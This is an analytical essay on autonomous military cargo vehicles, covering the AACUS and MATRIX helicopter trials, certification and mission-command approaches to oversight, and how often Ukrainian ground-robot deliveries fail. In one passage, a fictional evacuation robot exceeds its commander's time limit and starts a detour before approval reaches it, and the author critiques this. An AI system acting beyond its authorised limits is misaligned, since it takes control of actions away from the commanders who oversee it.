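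The Navy developed the Autonomous Aerial Cargo/Utility System (AACUS) to choose a landing spot for itself. U.S. Naval Institute's *Autonomous Flight System Changes Game* puts the cost at $98 million over five years. The Office of Naval Research and the manufacturer Aurora Flight Sciences produced a kit of sensors and software that can convert an existing helicopter, and they tested it on a UH-1 "Huey". Paduano, Wissler and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous cargo delivery system*, an Aurora patent, describe a typical delivery:

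1. Staff at the main base send the helicopter its launch, flight and approach routes, along with two contingency plans. A Marine at the outpost marks a touchdown spot on a handheld device.
2. The base orders the launch, and the helicopter flies from one waypoint (a programmed position) to the next. Lidar, radar and cameras look for wires, towers and trees, and the software plans a path around them. At 110 knots (about 200 km/h), it needs to detect obstacles some 300 metres ahead to swerve or slow down in time.
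3. At a set waypoint before the descent, the helicopter asks the outpost for permission to land.
4. About 1 km away, or 55 seconds before touchdown, it begins to scan the landing zone.
5. At 400 metres, or 30 seconds before touchdown, the software judges whether the chosen spot is usable. If not, it looks for another and proposes it to the Marine, who can approve it, choose a different one, wave the helicopter off or abort the mission.
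6. If the Marine doesn't answer in time, the helicopter can break off by itself and fly to a holding point.

A wave-off aborts the approach but allows another attempt. The Marine can order one at any stage of the descent. The inventors suggest the lidar could also recognise the arm signals Marines already use to guide helicopters.

The Marine is on the loop while the helicopter is on its way, and back in the loop for the landing, which requires permission. Under the patent's timings, the Marine has about 20 seconds to consider an alternative landing spot, from 30 to 10 seconds before touchdown.

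At the final demonstration in December 2017, a Marine who had never used the system received a handheld tablet and 15 minutes of training, according to the Office of Naval Research's *Special Delivery* (2017). The Marine ordered supplies, chose the destination and then added a no-fly zone at the last moment, and the helicopter selected another landing site.

### What the AACUS trials found

Costello and colleagues later examined the test flights as if the Navy had been deciding whether to certify the system. A safety pilot was aboard on every flight, as the Federal Aviation Administration required. On six flights in Virginia in December 2017 and January 2018, the helicopter made 33 autonomous landings with no safety problems. The contract required a landing spot with a radius of 10 metres, at least another 10 metres from any obstacle, and a slope of less than 3 degrees. When a tester drove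 a golf cart into the landing zone, the helicopter broke off its approach and flew a planned escape route.

However, the software stopped searching as soon as it found a spot that met its rules. On one flight the pilot overrode two of its choices because one was too close to a road and the other to people on the ground. On another, the pilot landed nearer to some visiting senior officers because they were waiting to see the helicopter, which the software could not have learned from any sensor.

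In spring 2018 the helicopter supplied Marines during an exercise in the Californian desert, where the Marines chose landing zones that nobody had cleared for a test. It made 46 more autonomous landings over 15 flights, including a series in dust so thick that the pilot considered it a full brownout. In one failure, Marines at a dirt runway had marked the landing spot with sandbags, as their procedures require, but the software treated the sandbags as obstacles and picked a different spot. The pilot took over and landed where the Marines wanted. In another, during a water delivery, the software rejected ground because of plants that a trained pilot would have ignored, and the pilot again landed by hand.

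Costello and colleagues concluded that AACUS, as programmed, was unsuitable for landing at unprepared sites and would not have received Navy clearance. But they found that none of its decisions would have caused an unsafe condition. AACUS was a technology demonstrator. Its makers had programmed it with a large safety margin and never intended it for operational use.

These results support keeping a supervisor, since a person repeatedly understood the situation better than the software. They are less encouraging about supervising by tablet, because the person who rescued those deliveries was a test pilot in the cockpit who could switch off the software and fly. A Marine with 15 minutes of training could suggest a different spot, but that would not help if the software rejected it for the same reason. A supervisor needs either the authority to overrule the software's safety check and enough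 knowledge to do so safely, or a trained pilot who can take over remotely.

### MATRIX, Near Earth Autonomy and the decisions that remain

Sikorsky's MATRIX software had similar abilities by 2018. Breaking Defense (2018) reported trials in which a helicopter took off, avoided wires, towers and moving vehicles, used lidar to choose a safe landing zone, and landed. Sikorsky has since fitted MATRIX to an optionally piloted Black Hawk. Lockheed Martin's *Demonstrating MATRIX Flight Autonomy to the U.S. Marine Corps* (2025) reports that it had flown autonomously for more than 700 hours by August 2025.

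That month, a US National Guard sergeant who was not a pilot and had trained for less than an hour commanded the Black Hawk with a tablet during an exercise in Michigan. According to Lockheed Martin's *U.S. Soldier Becomes First to Plan and Execute Autonomous Black Hawk Missions* (2025), a soldier on a boat on Lake Huron planned and ran a resupply flight from 70 nautical miles (130 km) away. The helicopter also hovered by itself while soldiers attached a 2,900-pound (1,300 kg) water tank underneath. According to The Watch, an operator can change the route during flight, the helicopter doesn't need constant contact, and several people can give it instructions at different points in a mission.

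The Pittsburgh company Near Earth Autonomy built on its work for AACUS to develop Captain. The system handles take-off, navigation with or without satellite signals, obstacle avoidance and landing, and it accepts new instructions in flight, according to Autonomy Global's *Near Earth Autonomy Awarded Program to Prototype Autonomous Logistics Aircraft* (2026). The company says people with light training will be able to request, dispatch, monitor and redirect deliveries, while the software changes the flight path around hazards without a remote operator. Its smaller Firefly system lets crews plan a flight without knowing the route beforehand or whether the landing site is level and clear, which is the opposite of Lava's method.

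Each design leaves people a different set of decisions:

| System | What people decide before departure | What people can decide on the way | What the software decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava's cargo robot | Load, destination and the route to scan | Corrections to the track, speed on each stretch, when to drive manually | Steering and how to deal with obstacles |
| AACUS | Load, routes, contingency plans and preferred touchdown spot | Permission to land, choice of another spot, wave-off, abort | Path around obstacles, whether a spot is safe, which alternatives to offer |
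| MATRIX | Load, destination and task | Changes of route or task | Route, avoidance of obstacles and threats, landing |
| Captain | What to send, where and when | Changes of task or destination | Flight path, avoidance of hazards, landing |

The descriptions of the two newer systems come mostly from the companies that sell them. Both companies won contracts in April 2026 to build prototype cargo helicopters for the Marines, but Janes reports that the programme had to restart in 2024 after two earlier contestants failed to meet its requirements in flight tests. A Marine Corps officer told Military Times and others at a conference that the prototypes would very likely not yet be completely autonomous for a related trial in 2027.

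AACUS was designed to ask a person's permission before landing. Newer systems can do more without a person. Honeywell (2025), Near Earth's partner on an Army Black Hawk, says the helicopter will be able to fly without a remote pilot or a continuous data link. If it works as described, the Army could use the same helicopter with someone approving every landing, with someone watching and intervening only when necessary, or with nobody watching.

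## The case for vehicles that can finish a delivery without human contact

A supervisor can help a vehicle only while the two can communicate. The most permissive view of control is based on the assumption that a capable enemy will sometimes prevent this, by jamming the link or by tracing its signals to the vehicle or the operator. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) warn that a machine that needs a continuous, high-bandwidth link gives the enemy one more thing to attack. According to UNIAN, Danylo Tsvok of the Ukrainian Defence Ministry's AI centre considers the ability to work under intense electronic warfare key to the contest with Russia.

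Operators steer most of Ukraine's roughly one thousand daily robot missions remotely, so links often hold despite Russian jamming. But supporters of unsupervised operation argue that the link is most likely to fail when troops most need supplies, because an enemy has good reason to jam it during an assault. Suppose a position has a working link on 27 days of a 30-day month, and the enemy jams it on the other three while attacking. A robot that depends on the link can run on 90 percent of days, but not on the days when the position uses most of its ammunition.

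A commander can partly guard against this by stocking the position in advance. Routes also change fastest in heavy fighting, so the drive may be hardest for the software just when no operator can help.

A supply vehicle also carries no weapon. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum from the Harvard Human Rights Clinic to delegates at international weapons talks, warns that autonomous weapons would make "life-and-death determinations" that only humans have made until now. That objection doesn't apply to a robot carrying water, because it doesn't decide to kill anyone.

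Other objections do apply. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful human command*, points out that an unarmed underwater vehicle could damage a protected reef or stray into another country's waters. A cargo robot could run someone over, or draw a drone strike that sets off its ammunition near bystanders. A robot that evacuates a casualty also makes choices that a life depends on.

Supporters conclude that if nobody can oversee the vehicle on the way, people should oversee it before it leaves. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) calls this indirect control, meaning the trust people can place in a system's performance. Direct control is how far the machine depends on a person, for example whether an operator can override it. The paper quotes a US delegation's argument at international talks that an operator who reflexively approves every strike exercises little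 judgement, whereas automation can put human judgement into effect. Similarly, a tired operator who approves every road crossing without looking adds little to a well-tested rule, though an attentive one may notice a danger that the tests left out.

### Certification in place of live control

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposed "meaningful human certification" in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). She was responding to calls for "meaningful human control" of weapons, a phrase with no agreed definition. In her view, such control often means asking people to make decisions under pressures that cause mistakes. In 1994, US fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. People were in control throughout, and one investigation found that 130 human errors had contributed.

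Cummings proposed that people certify a weapon at two levels. A senior decision-maker certifies that a target is legitimate and the conditions under which it is. The manufacturer and the armed forces that buy the weapon must then prove by rigorous testing that it identifies targets and responds to events better than a person would in similar circumstances. She judged that the Tomahawk cruise missile already met this standard against fixed, well-mapped targets such as buildings, but that no weapon relying on machine learning met it against moving targets.

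Much of this also applies to supply vehicles. A commander can certify the destination, route and load, while the manufacturer and the army prove that the vehicle can make the trip. The comparison with a person applies too. While the link works, the robot should do at least as well as a remote driver. Once the link is gone, the alternatives are soldiers carrying the load or no delivery, so a much clumsier robot might be worth sending. That lower standard applies only to getting the cargo through, and the robot should still be no more dangerous to bystanders than a soldier would be.

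In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) argues for giving up live control of weapons because they move too fast for people to oversee meaningfully. That reason applies less well to a ground robot travelling at 10 km/h, which an operator can keep up with. Certification could therefore justify letting the robot continue during an outage, but not removing the operator while the link works.

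Certification is also hard to do. Cummings acknowledged in 2019 that engineers could not predict when vision software would misidentify an object. Self-driving cars have since shown how much can surprise their developers. She sorts their 2023 crashes in California as follows:

| Cause | Share of crashes | Did developers anticipate it? |
|---|---|---|
| The car probably braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, and another vehicle hit it from behind | 50% | No |
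| The car responded badly to someone's unexpected action | 33% | No |
| The car failed to detect something | 10% | Yes |
| The car detected its surroundings correctly but planned badly | 7% | Yes |

Cummings argues that simulation alone can't make such a system ready for use, because the two causes behind 83 percent of the crashes emerged only on real roads. If a cargo robot without human contact stopped for an imaginary obstacle on an empty track in the kill zone, no traffic would hit it from behind, but nobody could tell it to drive on. She adds that every self-driving car company still relies on remote staff to interpret scenes or take over. Sending a robot across a battlefield without that help would be a large step.

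*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that current methods don't support broad claims about the behaviour of AI systems that pursue goals through many steps, use tools and retain memories. Narrower claims may be possible as the methods mature. Testers could certify a system for a limited mission, measure how much its behaviour varies between runs, and add software that checks high-consequence actions against fixed rules before the system takes them.

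For a cargo robot, a narrow certificate might cover one model on dry tracks, at up to 10 km/h, with a route scan less than a day old, but not the same robot in mud. A robot that learns from each trip could also stop matching its certificate without any software update, because the information it stores changes how it behaves. Richard and colleagues therefore treat approval as something to renew during service. A robot that follows fixed rules along a scanned path would avoid much of this difficulty but would cope less well with a blocked road.

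Moving oversight to before departure also requires enough testers. The Pentagon's operational test office lost much of its workforce in 2025. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the US government's audit agency, GAO, found that the remaining staff had too much work and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. A letter to the defence secretary from members of Congress opposed to the cuts, released by Senator Warren's office (2026), cites the audit's figures. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 while the number of programmes under oversight fell from 265 to 173, so the load rose from about two programmes per civilian post to almost six. The military services also run their own tests, but an army that gives up live control while cutting independent testing has less oversight both before departure and during the delivery.

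### Command by intent

The other way to oversee a vehicle in advance is to give it orders the way a commander gives them to a junior officer. Under mission command, which began in the Prussian army and is now NATO's overarching command philosophy, a commander states a mission's purpose, required result and acceptable risk. The subordinate decides how to achieve that result and can change the plan when circumstances change.

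Devitt introduced the term "meaningful human command" for applying command to autonomous systems. Under this proposal, commanders would write an "advance control directive" for any period when they can't intervene, modelled on the documents in which patients record which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide. The directive would state the authorised missions, the commander's goals and risk preferences, who is responsible for what, how to recover a damaged vehicle and what records it must keep. Before signing one, the commander would practise in simulation, with slow missions speeded up. The commander could then see the important decisions from a slow five-hour mission within a few minutes, while still paying attention.

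Devitt also cites extensive evidence that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change in ways they hadn't foreseen. Conditions on a battlefield can change just as quickly. Devitt replies that designers can limit what a machine does, so it may be possible to plan acceptably for some of its functions.

Hepworth and colleagues, a team of Australian researchers, use the same term for a broader form of delegation. Devitt's directive sets out authorised actions for a range of scenarios, whereas their machine receives a purpose and limits and works out its own actions. They illustrate the concept with a fictional casualty evacuation by a robot whose abilities are also fictional.

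### The evacuation scenario

In the scenario, an attack leaves a soldier unconscious and in urgent need of surgery. Surface-to-air missiles make evacuation by air too dangerous, so the commander turns to the unit's AI-enabled ground robot. Its console offers three routes, with estimates of journey time, chance of detection, energy use and risk of breakdown:

- a fast route over open ground, with the highest risk of detection
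- a partly covered off-road route under trees, with moderate risk but frequent debris
- a well-hidden route over steep, narrow ground, which is slow and might exhaust the battery

The commander chooses the partly covered route and gives the order aloud. The robot must put concealment ahead of speed and report at once if its exposure to detection rises above the normal limit. If leaving the planned route would add more than 5 percent to the expected journey time, it must notify the commander and recommend what to do. Before it leaves, the robot repeats back the mission, route and main limits.

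On the way, the robot raises more dust than expected on the dry track, which could reveal its position. It slows down, which adds 2 to 3 percent to the journey time, and sends a short message to explain why. The commander agrees with the decision.

Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and going round it would add 7 percent. The robot sends a burst message, a brief transmission instead of a continuous link, to report the detour, the greater risk of mechanical trouble and the casualty's stable condition, but the message doesn't get through. The robot sends another saying that it is in a communications dead zone and is starting the detour immediately to save time. The commander receives the notification when the robot is already partway round, approves the detour and tells it to continue. The robot delivers the casualty to the field hospital.

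Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as the kind of initiative a commander would expect from a human subordinate. The robot exceeded its limit to serve the larger purpose of saving the soldier. But the order required only that it notify the commander, and didn't specify what to do if the notification failed. The robot decided that itself and had already acted by the time approval came.

The scenario is also an easy case. On an hour-long journey, the limit is 3 minutes and the detour takes 4.2, so the robot exceeds its authority by little more than a minute. If the earlier slowdown counts towards the same limit, the total delay is 9 or 10 percent, nearly twice what the commander allowed. In a real order, the commander would have to specify whether delays add up.

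A successful delivery does not show why the robot took the detour. It may have correctly weighed the soldier's condition, or a software error may have given too much weight to finishing quickly. Richard and colleagues describe this difficulty in a military planning system that reorders its priorities, where good adaptation and a misreading of the commander's intent can look identical from outside. Testers would need to vary the facts, for example by making the detour much more dangerous, and check whether the robot's choice changes when it should.

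Hepworth and colleagues revise an earlier assessment of whether mission command suits machines, changing the answer from "yes and no" to "yes" for commander's intent, orders and, within limits, initiative. They base this partly on a scenario they invented, including the robot's success in it. They also acknowledge that researchers have yet to measure, or even define, a machine's understanding of a mission. They require extensive communication between commander and robot. Much of it can take place before departure so that the robot can cope with an outage, but they don't propose ignoring the robot once it leaves.

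### A broken bridge and a village

Suppose a robot is carrying 250 kg of ammunition to an infantry position, and its communications link has failed. It reaches a bridge on its approved route, but the bridge is down, and the only detour passes through an inhabited village.

The evacuation order would handle this badly. If the detour adds 4 percent to the journey, the robot can take it without even trying to notify anyone, because the limit concerns time. If it adds 7 percent, the robot should try to ask, but it has already shown in the scenario that it may go ahead when nobody answers. Neither limit mentions the villagers. The order would need to answer these questions in advance:

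| What the order must settle | A possible instruction |
|---|---|
| Which places count as inhabited? | Treat every settlement on the map as inhabited unless a person confirmed today that it is empty. |
| Does the load matter? | Never enter a settlement with ammunition. Enter with water or a casualty only if there is no other route. |
| How should the robot drive there? | Keep to walking pace, stop for anyone nearby and don't park. |
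| Which limits can it exceed if nobody answers? | It can exceed the time limit, but not the ban on settlements. |
| What should it do instead? | Wait under cover at a named point for 30 minutes while trying the link, then return. |
| What if it breaks down in a village? | Send its position and keep the cargo locked until the named recovery team arrives. |

Under these instructions the robot turns back, and the infantry go without their ammunition. Within the laws of war, a commander might accept more risk to the villagers if the position were about to fall. But the robot's instructions reflect only what the commander knew at departure. Since then, the villagers may have fled or the infantry may have withdrawn. An operator with a working link could find out and change the order.

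Planning software could at least identify the village beforehand. It could remove each bridge or narrow passage from the map in turn, calculate the detour and show the commander any detour that enters a settlement. A route with four such points has only 15 combinations of blockages, so the software could check them all. This method would miss a group of refugees on an open track, so the robot would also need a general rule about people, and sensors good enough to apply it.

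A soldier driving a truck without a radio might face the same choice at the bridge. Armies accept that soldiers sometimes decide alone, because training and experience help them deal with things the order left out. The soldier could ask a villager whether the road was safe, or notice children playing beside it. A robot has only its order, its sensors and its general rules. If the order doesn't mention settlements, the safer default is for the robot to turn back. A commander who wants to send ammunition through a village then has to authorise that village by name.

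## How often deliveries fail, and why

People often confuse vehicle faults with failed deliveries when they describe how reliable autonomous resupply vehicles are. If a working vehicle turns back at a broken bridge, an engineer would record no fault, but a supply officer would record a failed delivery because the infantry didn't get their ammunition.

### Reliability and mission success

Reliability is the probability that a vehicle runs for a given time, under given conditions, without breaking down. The mean time between failures (MTBF) is its average running time from one breakdown to the next. If breakdowns come at random and at a steady average rate, then

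R = exp(−t ÷ MTBF)

where R is the reliability over a trip of t hours. The Lowy Institute cites a Ukrainian soldier whose unit sent one Termit, a small tracked robot, on 18 sorties in a month. It spent 88.5 hours on the move, or about 4.9 hours per sortie. Suppose its MTBF is 50 hours. Its reliability over one sortie is then exp(−4.9 ÷ 50) = 0.91, so about one sortie in eleven ends in a breakdown.

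Robots are more likely to fail on longer trips. A battalion commander in the 57th Motorized Brigade says in Ukrinform's *Evacuation Under Fire* that a single evacuation can take 15 to 20 hours. Over 20 hours, the same robot's reliability drops to 67 percent. The formula also overestimates the reliability of new and worn-out machines, which break down more often than those in mid-life. "Nazar", the robot commander in the 108th Separate Assault Battalion, told ArmyInform that many models fail on their first operational use, according to Euromaidan Press.

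Availability is the share of time that a vehicle is ready for use, so it depends on repairs as well as breakdowns. Euromaidan Press reports that the maker of the Ravlyk robot replaces wheels for free so that repairs take a week instead of a month. If a robot typically runs for 30 days before it needs a wheel, it is available 50 percent of the time with month-long repairs and 81 percent with week-long ones, though it is equally reliable in both cases. The 90 percent figure for the K-MAX in Afghanistan measured availability.

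The mission success rate is the share of attempted deliveries that arrive, regardless of why the others failed. It differs from the share of vehicles that survive because a drone can destroy a robot on its way back from a successful delivery, and a robot that never arrived can be returned to service. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian troops show evacuation of damaged ground robots from outskirts of Pokrovsk* describes soldiers of the 25th Airborne Brigade recovering robots that had failed to reach their destination.

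### What units report

The Lowy Institute repeats a Ukrainian officer's figure that robots fail to arrive four times out of five "in some conditions". It appears to come from the Kyiv Independent's *In Ukraine’s drone-dominated battlefield, critically wounded face slim chance to survive*, an article about evacuating the wounded, in which the officer is "Webster", a deputy battalion commander in the 38th Marine Brigade. The article attributes the failures to terrain as well as drones. It doesn't include the words "in some conditions", but they are a sensible addition. Webster also told the Kyiv Independent how he plans routes into Myrnohrad, where Russian drones controlled every approach. He didn't say how many trips the figure covers or over what period, so it is one officer's estimate, probably from one of the hardest sectors.

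Other reports from that part of the front also describe frequent failures. In November 2025, Ihor, an officer in the 7th Corps' unmanned systems department, told the BBC that on average one robot in three reached Pokrovsk (*In Ukraine's 'kill-zone', robots are a lifeline to troops*). The Insider's *Robots in arms* reports that a supply robot near Pokrovsk survived an average of two sorties.

The title of Isegoria's blog post *If they ran 100 missions like that, 95 would fail* (2025) also gives a striking figure without its context. The quote comes from an interview in CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine’s Frontline* with Eugene, the company commander in the 92nd Assault Brigade. He was describing one evacuation by another unit, which relied entirely on a Starlink connection that kept dropping. In Small Wars Journal's *The Robot Medics of Ukraine’s Frontline* (2025), which draws on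 interviews from that summer, he says his own company lost two robots in its last 60 missions. That is a loss rate of 3.3 percent, although with so few losses the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.4 and 11.5 percent.

Conditions can also worsen quickly. In *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots “Persian elephants”*, Mukhina (2026) reports that a Khartia commander said robots near Kupiansk now last three or four missions, down from 12 to 15. He blames attack drones and mines. According to UNIAN, "Mathematician", who commands a robot unit in the Khartia corps' Lava regiment, told Business Insider that a robot lasts three or four missions in the Kharkiv region and 15 to 20 elsewhere. Both reports may come from the same man, so they don't necessarily confirm each other. But Khartia's chief medical officer independently told the Kyiv Independent that Russian drones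 had recently begun to target robots intensely in a sector where the robots used to move smoothly.

| Source of the figure | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| "Webster", 38th Marine Brigade | 4 in 5 | Robots that don't reach the positions |
| Ihor, 7th Corps | 2 in 3 | Robots that don't reach Pokrovsk |
| The Insider, near Pokrovsk | 2 sorties | Average life of a supply robot |
| Khartia commander, near Kupiansk | 3 or 4 missions, once 12 to 15 | Life of a robot |
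| "Mathematician", outside the Kharkiv region | 15 to 20 missions | Life of a robot |
| Eugene, 92nd Assault Brigade | 2 in 60 | Robots lost per mission |

The average number of missions a robot lasts gives a rough loss rate. If robots last four missions on average, counting the one that destroys them, the chance of loss is one in four per mission. An average of three or four missions means a loss rate of 25 to 33 percent per mission, and an average of 15 to 20 means 5 to 7 percent. Some of those losses happen after the robot has delivered its load. If the journeys out and back are equally dangerous, a robot with a 25 to 33 percent chance of loss over the round trip has a 13 to 18 percent chance of loss on the way out. Even near Kupiansk, then, more than 80 percent of loads could arrive, before allowing for breakdowns and robots that turn back.

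Some figures are too incomplete even for this calculation. The platoon commander "Miami" spoke of losing three or four robots in a week, but without the number of trips, four losses could mean a failure rate of 4 percent (100 trips) or 50 percent (eight trips). TechRadar's *'UGVs are the new future of warfare'*, citing The Independent, reports that 10 to 15 percent of deployed robots are lost, though many are later repaired. That is a share of vehicles over an unstated period, not of trips.

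Reporters have rarely watched a whole night's deliveries. *Russia and Ukraine wage high-tech war in the 'death zone'* (Indyukhova, 2026) describes one such night near Kupiansk. A robot called "Dream" left around midnight on a trip that should have taken two hours. Halfway there it stopped because of a drone, and about an hour later a drone attack set its cargo on fire. The commander expected mechanics to repair Dream. The other deliveries arrived, but the article doesn't give their number.

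### Why the official totals can't give a success rate

The Defence Ministry's monthly counts include only successful missions. According to The Insider, units must document a mission's completion to earn points for it, so a mission in which the robot burns on the way earns none and isn't counted. *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026) gives the ministry's total for roughly the first half of the year, but not the number of attempts.

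October's 31,398 completed missions could therefore represent about 39,000 attempts at an 80 percent success rate, or 157,000 at 20 percent. The supply of robots helps to narrow the range. The monthly totals from January to October add up to about 171,000 completed missions, so a 20 percent success rate would mean about 685,000 failures. Ukrainian industry delivered 15,000 robots in 2025, and President Zelensky asked manufacturers for 50,000 in 2026. Even if they had built all 50,000 by October and the fighting had destroyed every robot from both years, fewer than one in ten of those failures could have led to the loss of a robot.

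That is hard to reconcile with accounts from the worst sectors, where drones and mines destroy many of the robots that fail to arrive. Webster's figure could be right for Myrnohrad but almost certainly isn't for the whole front. The calculation can't establish the true rate because nobody has published how many robots return after failing to deliver.

Counts of destroyed vehicles don't show how often deliveries fail. The Insider reports that Oryx and Válka.online, two websites that count losses from published photographs and videos, had found 207 lost Ukrainian ground robots by 1 April 2026. The same article reports 22,000 Ukrainian robot missions in the first three months of that year alone, which would suggest a loss rate below 1 percent. The real rate must be higher, because many robots are destroyed without anyone publishing a picture. Official counts of the enemy's losses disagree too.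 *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) notes that the Ukrainian General Staff had counted only 3,213 since 2022. Part of the difference may be robots that were hit but survived.

Individual units publish similar totals. Ukraine's military intelligence service says its Artan unit's robots covered 4,258 km in the summer of 2026, delivered over 41 tonnes and rescued 45 soldiers. The service didn't disclose how many vehicles took part or how many trips they made, as London Loves Business' *The machines taking the bullets* points out.

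The ministry may already have the data to calculate the missing success rate. Delta is used to plan and track ground-robot missions, according to Bidochko, and its new request module records confirmed deliveries. Comparing planned missions with completed ones would give that rate, provided that the records separate failed missions from those a commander cancelled. Counting requests instead would hide failures, because a load that arrived on the third attempt would count as one success.

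### Which failures a person can prevent

Whether a robot is remotely controlled, supervised or unsupervised matters only for failures that a person or a program could have prevented, because a fault such as a broken axle stops the robot in all three cases.

| Cause | Examples | What an operator can do | What better software can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical failure | Overheated electronics, clogged wheels | Slow down or bring a damaged robot home | Warn of some faults earlier |
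| Software failure | Braking for an obstacle that isn't there | Take over, if the link works | Avoid the error |
| Operator error | A wrong turn, a rollover | Train, rest and use a second pair of eyes | Take over some of the driving |
| Enemy action | Drones, mines | Hide, wait or change route | React faster or vary the route |

Many breakdowns happen to machines that performed well in trials. Nazar blames mud, overheating electronics, weak components and real routes longer than those in tests. Bidochko writes that robots often encounter their hardest terrain for the first time in combat, and that a model suited to a town may fail in dense woodland. To narrow the gap between trials and real use, Brave1 tests robots in conditions as close to combat as possible, but the ministry's announcement gives no failure rates from those tests.

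Soldiers told Euromaidan Press about more specific faults, especially in foreign machines. On some robots, driving triggered a safety cut-off switch or shook the antennas loose. On others, the radio controls stopped working when a friendly drone flew nearby. The soldiers estimate Ukraine has nearly 200 robot models, and units modify almost every one before using it. Eugene's company takes about a week to modify each robot. The 93rd Brigade limits itself to ten trusted models, which makes faults easier to learn and parts easier to stock. Aircraft also wear out, and Eugene says heavy cargo multicopters last roughly 100 missions.

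Some obstacles would stop any driver. Euromaidan Press' *Four ground robots for one evacuation* describes glide bomb craters about five metres deep, trees blocking a route with no way round, and rivers that robots can't cross. An operator with a drone overhead may find another way, but sometimes the crew needs engineers. Losing the link can also end a trip. In Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware*, the electronic-warfare specialist Serhii "Flash" Beskrestnov warns that a remotely driven robot stops or goes out of control when it loses its link.

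Operators cause failures too. Eugene attributes one of his company's two losses to operator error and the other to an attack drone. Bohdan, who leads a robot crew in the First Separate Medical Battalion, told the Kyiv Independent that a wrong turn can have serious consequences and that an operator can accidentally tip out a wounded soldier. Causes also overlap. If an operator uses the same route for half a year and a drone ambushes the robot there, the official cause may be enemy action even though a better route could have saved the robot.

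A simple calculation shows why the largest cause matters most. Suppose a trip has a 91 percent chance of avoiding a breakdown, 98 percent of avoiding a software failure, 98 percent of avoiding a serious operator error and 70 percent of escaping the enemy. If the causes are independent, the chance of success is

0.91 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.61

Eliminating operator error would raise the chance of success only to 62 percent. Doubling the robot's speed would halve its time in the kill zone. If the danger from drones is constant over time, this would raise the chance of escaping them from 70 to 84 percent and the overall chance of success to 73 percent. The gain would be smaller where mines cause most of the losses, because a fast robot crosses as many mines as a slow one.

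This is a better argument for automation than operator error is. If software lets robots cross the kill zone faster than a person can drive them over a poor video link, it could prevent many losses that units now blame on the enemy. But it also has to avoid new failures at the higher speed. In this example, the gain disappears if the chance of a software failure rises from 2 percent to about 18 percent.

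### What tests have measured

Tests can record every attempt, but most have measured something easier than delivering cargo under fire. The K-MAX crashed once in more than 1,950 sorties, a rate of about 0.05 percent, but it flew above the range of small arms, and the crash rate excludes cancelled flights and late loads. The AACUS helicopter made 79 autonomous landings without an unsafe decision, but its safety pilots overruled at least five of its choices, and some of those deliveries would have landed in the wrong place without the pilots' intervention.

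*Feasibility of evacuation from the front line using unmanned ground vehicles* describes an experiment in which 470 participants fought 44 skirmishes in a virtual simulation. The defenders had evacuation robots close behind their line. They attempted an evacuation in 45 percent of the skirmishes, and the robots' loss rate was 53 percent. The number of trials is known, unlike in most reports from Ukraine. But the loss rate comes from a simulated platoon battle, so it is of little help in estimating losses on a real 15 km supply run through mud and under threat from drones.

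A useful measure for self-driving robots is how many times a person has to intervene per kilometre. The Lava regiment reported that its operator drove 1.4 km of the 20 km mission, but not how many times he took over. He could have driven that distance in one takeover or in ten short ones, which would average one intervention every 2 km.

The reliability formula works here if distance replaces time. Suppose a robot needs one intervention every 20 km on average, at random points, and that the trip would have failed without each one. Its chance of finishing a 20 km trip alone is exp(−20 ÷ 20), or 37 percent. At one intervention per 200 km, the chance rises to 90 percent, and a 99 percent chance requires about one per 2,000 km. A robot that seems almost independent to its supervisor may still fail too often to deliver unsupervised. The calculation underestimates the robot's chances if operators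 sometimes intervene out of caution, so a good trial would also record what the software was about to do before each intervention.

### Repeated attempts

An unreliable vehicle can still be useful to a unit that has several. If each trip has a 20 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of seven trips succeeds is 79 percent (1 − 0.8⁷). Raising that chance to 95 percent would take 14 trips.

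Haladei (2025), in *Ground drone evacuates wounded soldier despite mine blast and UAV strike*, reports that the First Separate Medical Battalion lost six robots, four of them from neighbouring units, in six failed attempts to reach a wounded soldier in a Russian-held settlement. A seventh robot brought him out 33 days after his injury. According to The Insider, it hit a mine on the way and drove the last 37 km of a 64 km journey on a damaged wheel. ArmyInform's *Rescuing a soldier on the 11th attempt* (2026) describes eight attempts by the 53rd Mechanized Brigade before a joint operation with the same medical battalion succeeded.

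These cases don't establish a success rate of one in seven or one in eleven, because units publicise rescues that end well. A soldier who died after the fifth attempt would probably not have made the news. In Militarnyi's *Khartiia ground drone evacuates wounded soldier 12 km from the front line*, "Mathematician" called robot evacuation a last resort and said it was "still not the highest level of reliability".

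The 79 percent also depends on the attempts being independent, which they often aren't. Suppose that on half of all days the enemy is watching the only route and no robot gets through, while on the other days each robot has a 40 percent chance. Each robot's average chance is still 20 percent. But if a unit sends all seven robots on one day, the chance that at least one arrives is only 49 percent, because they all fail if the enemy is watching the route that day. Spreading the attempts over several routes, or over several days if the troops can wait, improves the odds.

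### How many trips would prove 99 percent

Armies that want to certify a vehicle for unsupervised delivery need to know its success rate beforehand. Suppose they require 99 percent. A robot with exactly that success rate has a 0.99ⁿ chance of completing n independent trips without a failure. After 299 trips, that chance falls just below 5 percent. If a robot completes 299 trips without a failure, testers can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that its success rate is at least 99 percent. A single failure pushes the requirement up sharply:

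| Success rate to prove, with 95% confidence | Trips needed with no failures | Trips needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Even if all 15 missions with ULTRA vehicles at Fort Leonard Wood had gone perfectly, for example, they could have proved only that the success rate was at least about 82 percent.

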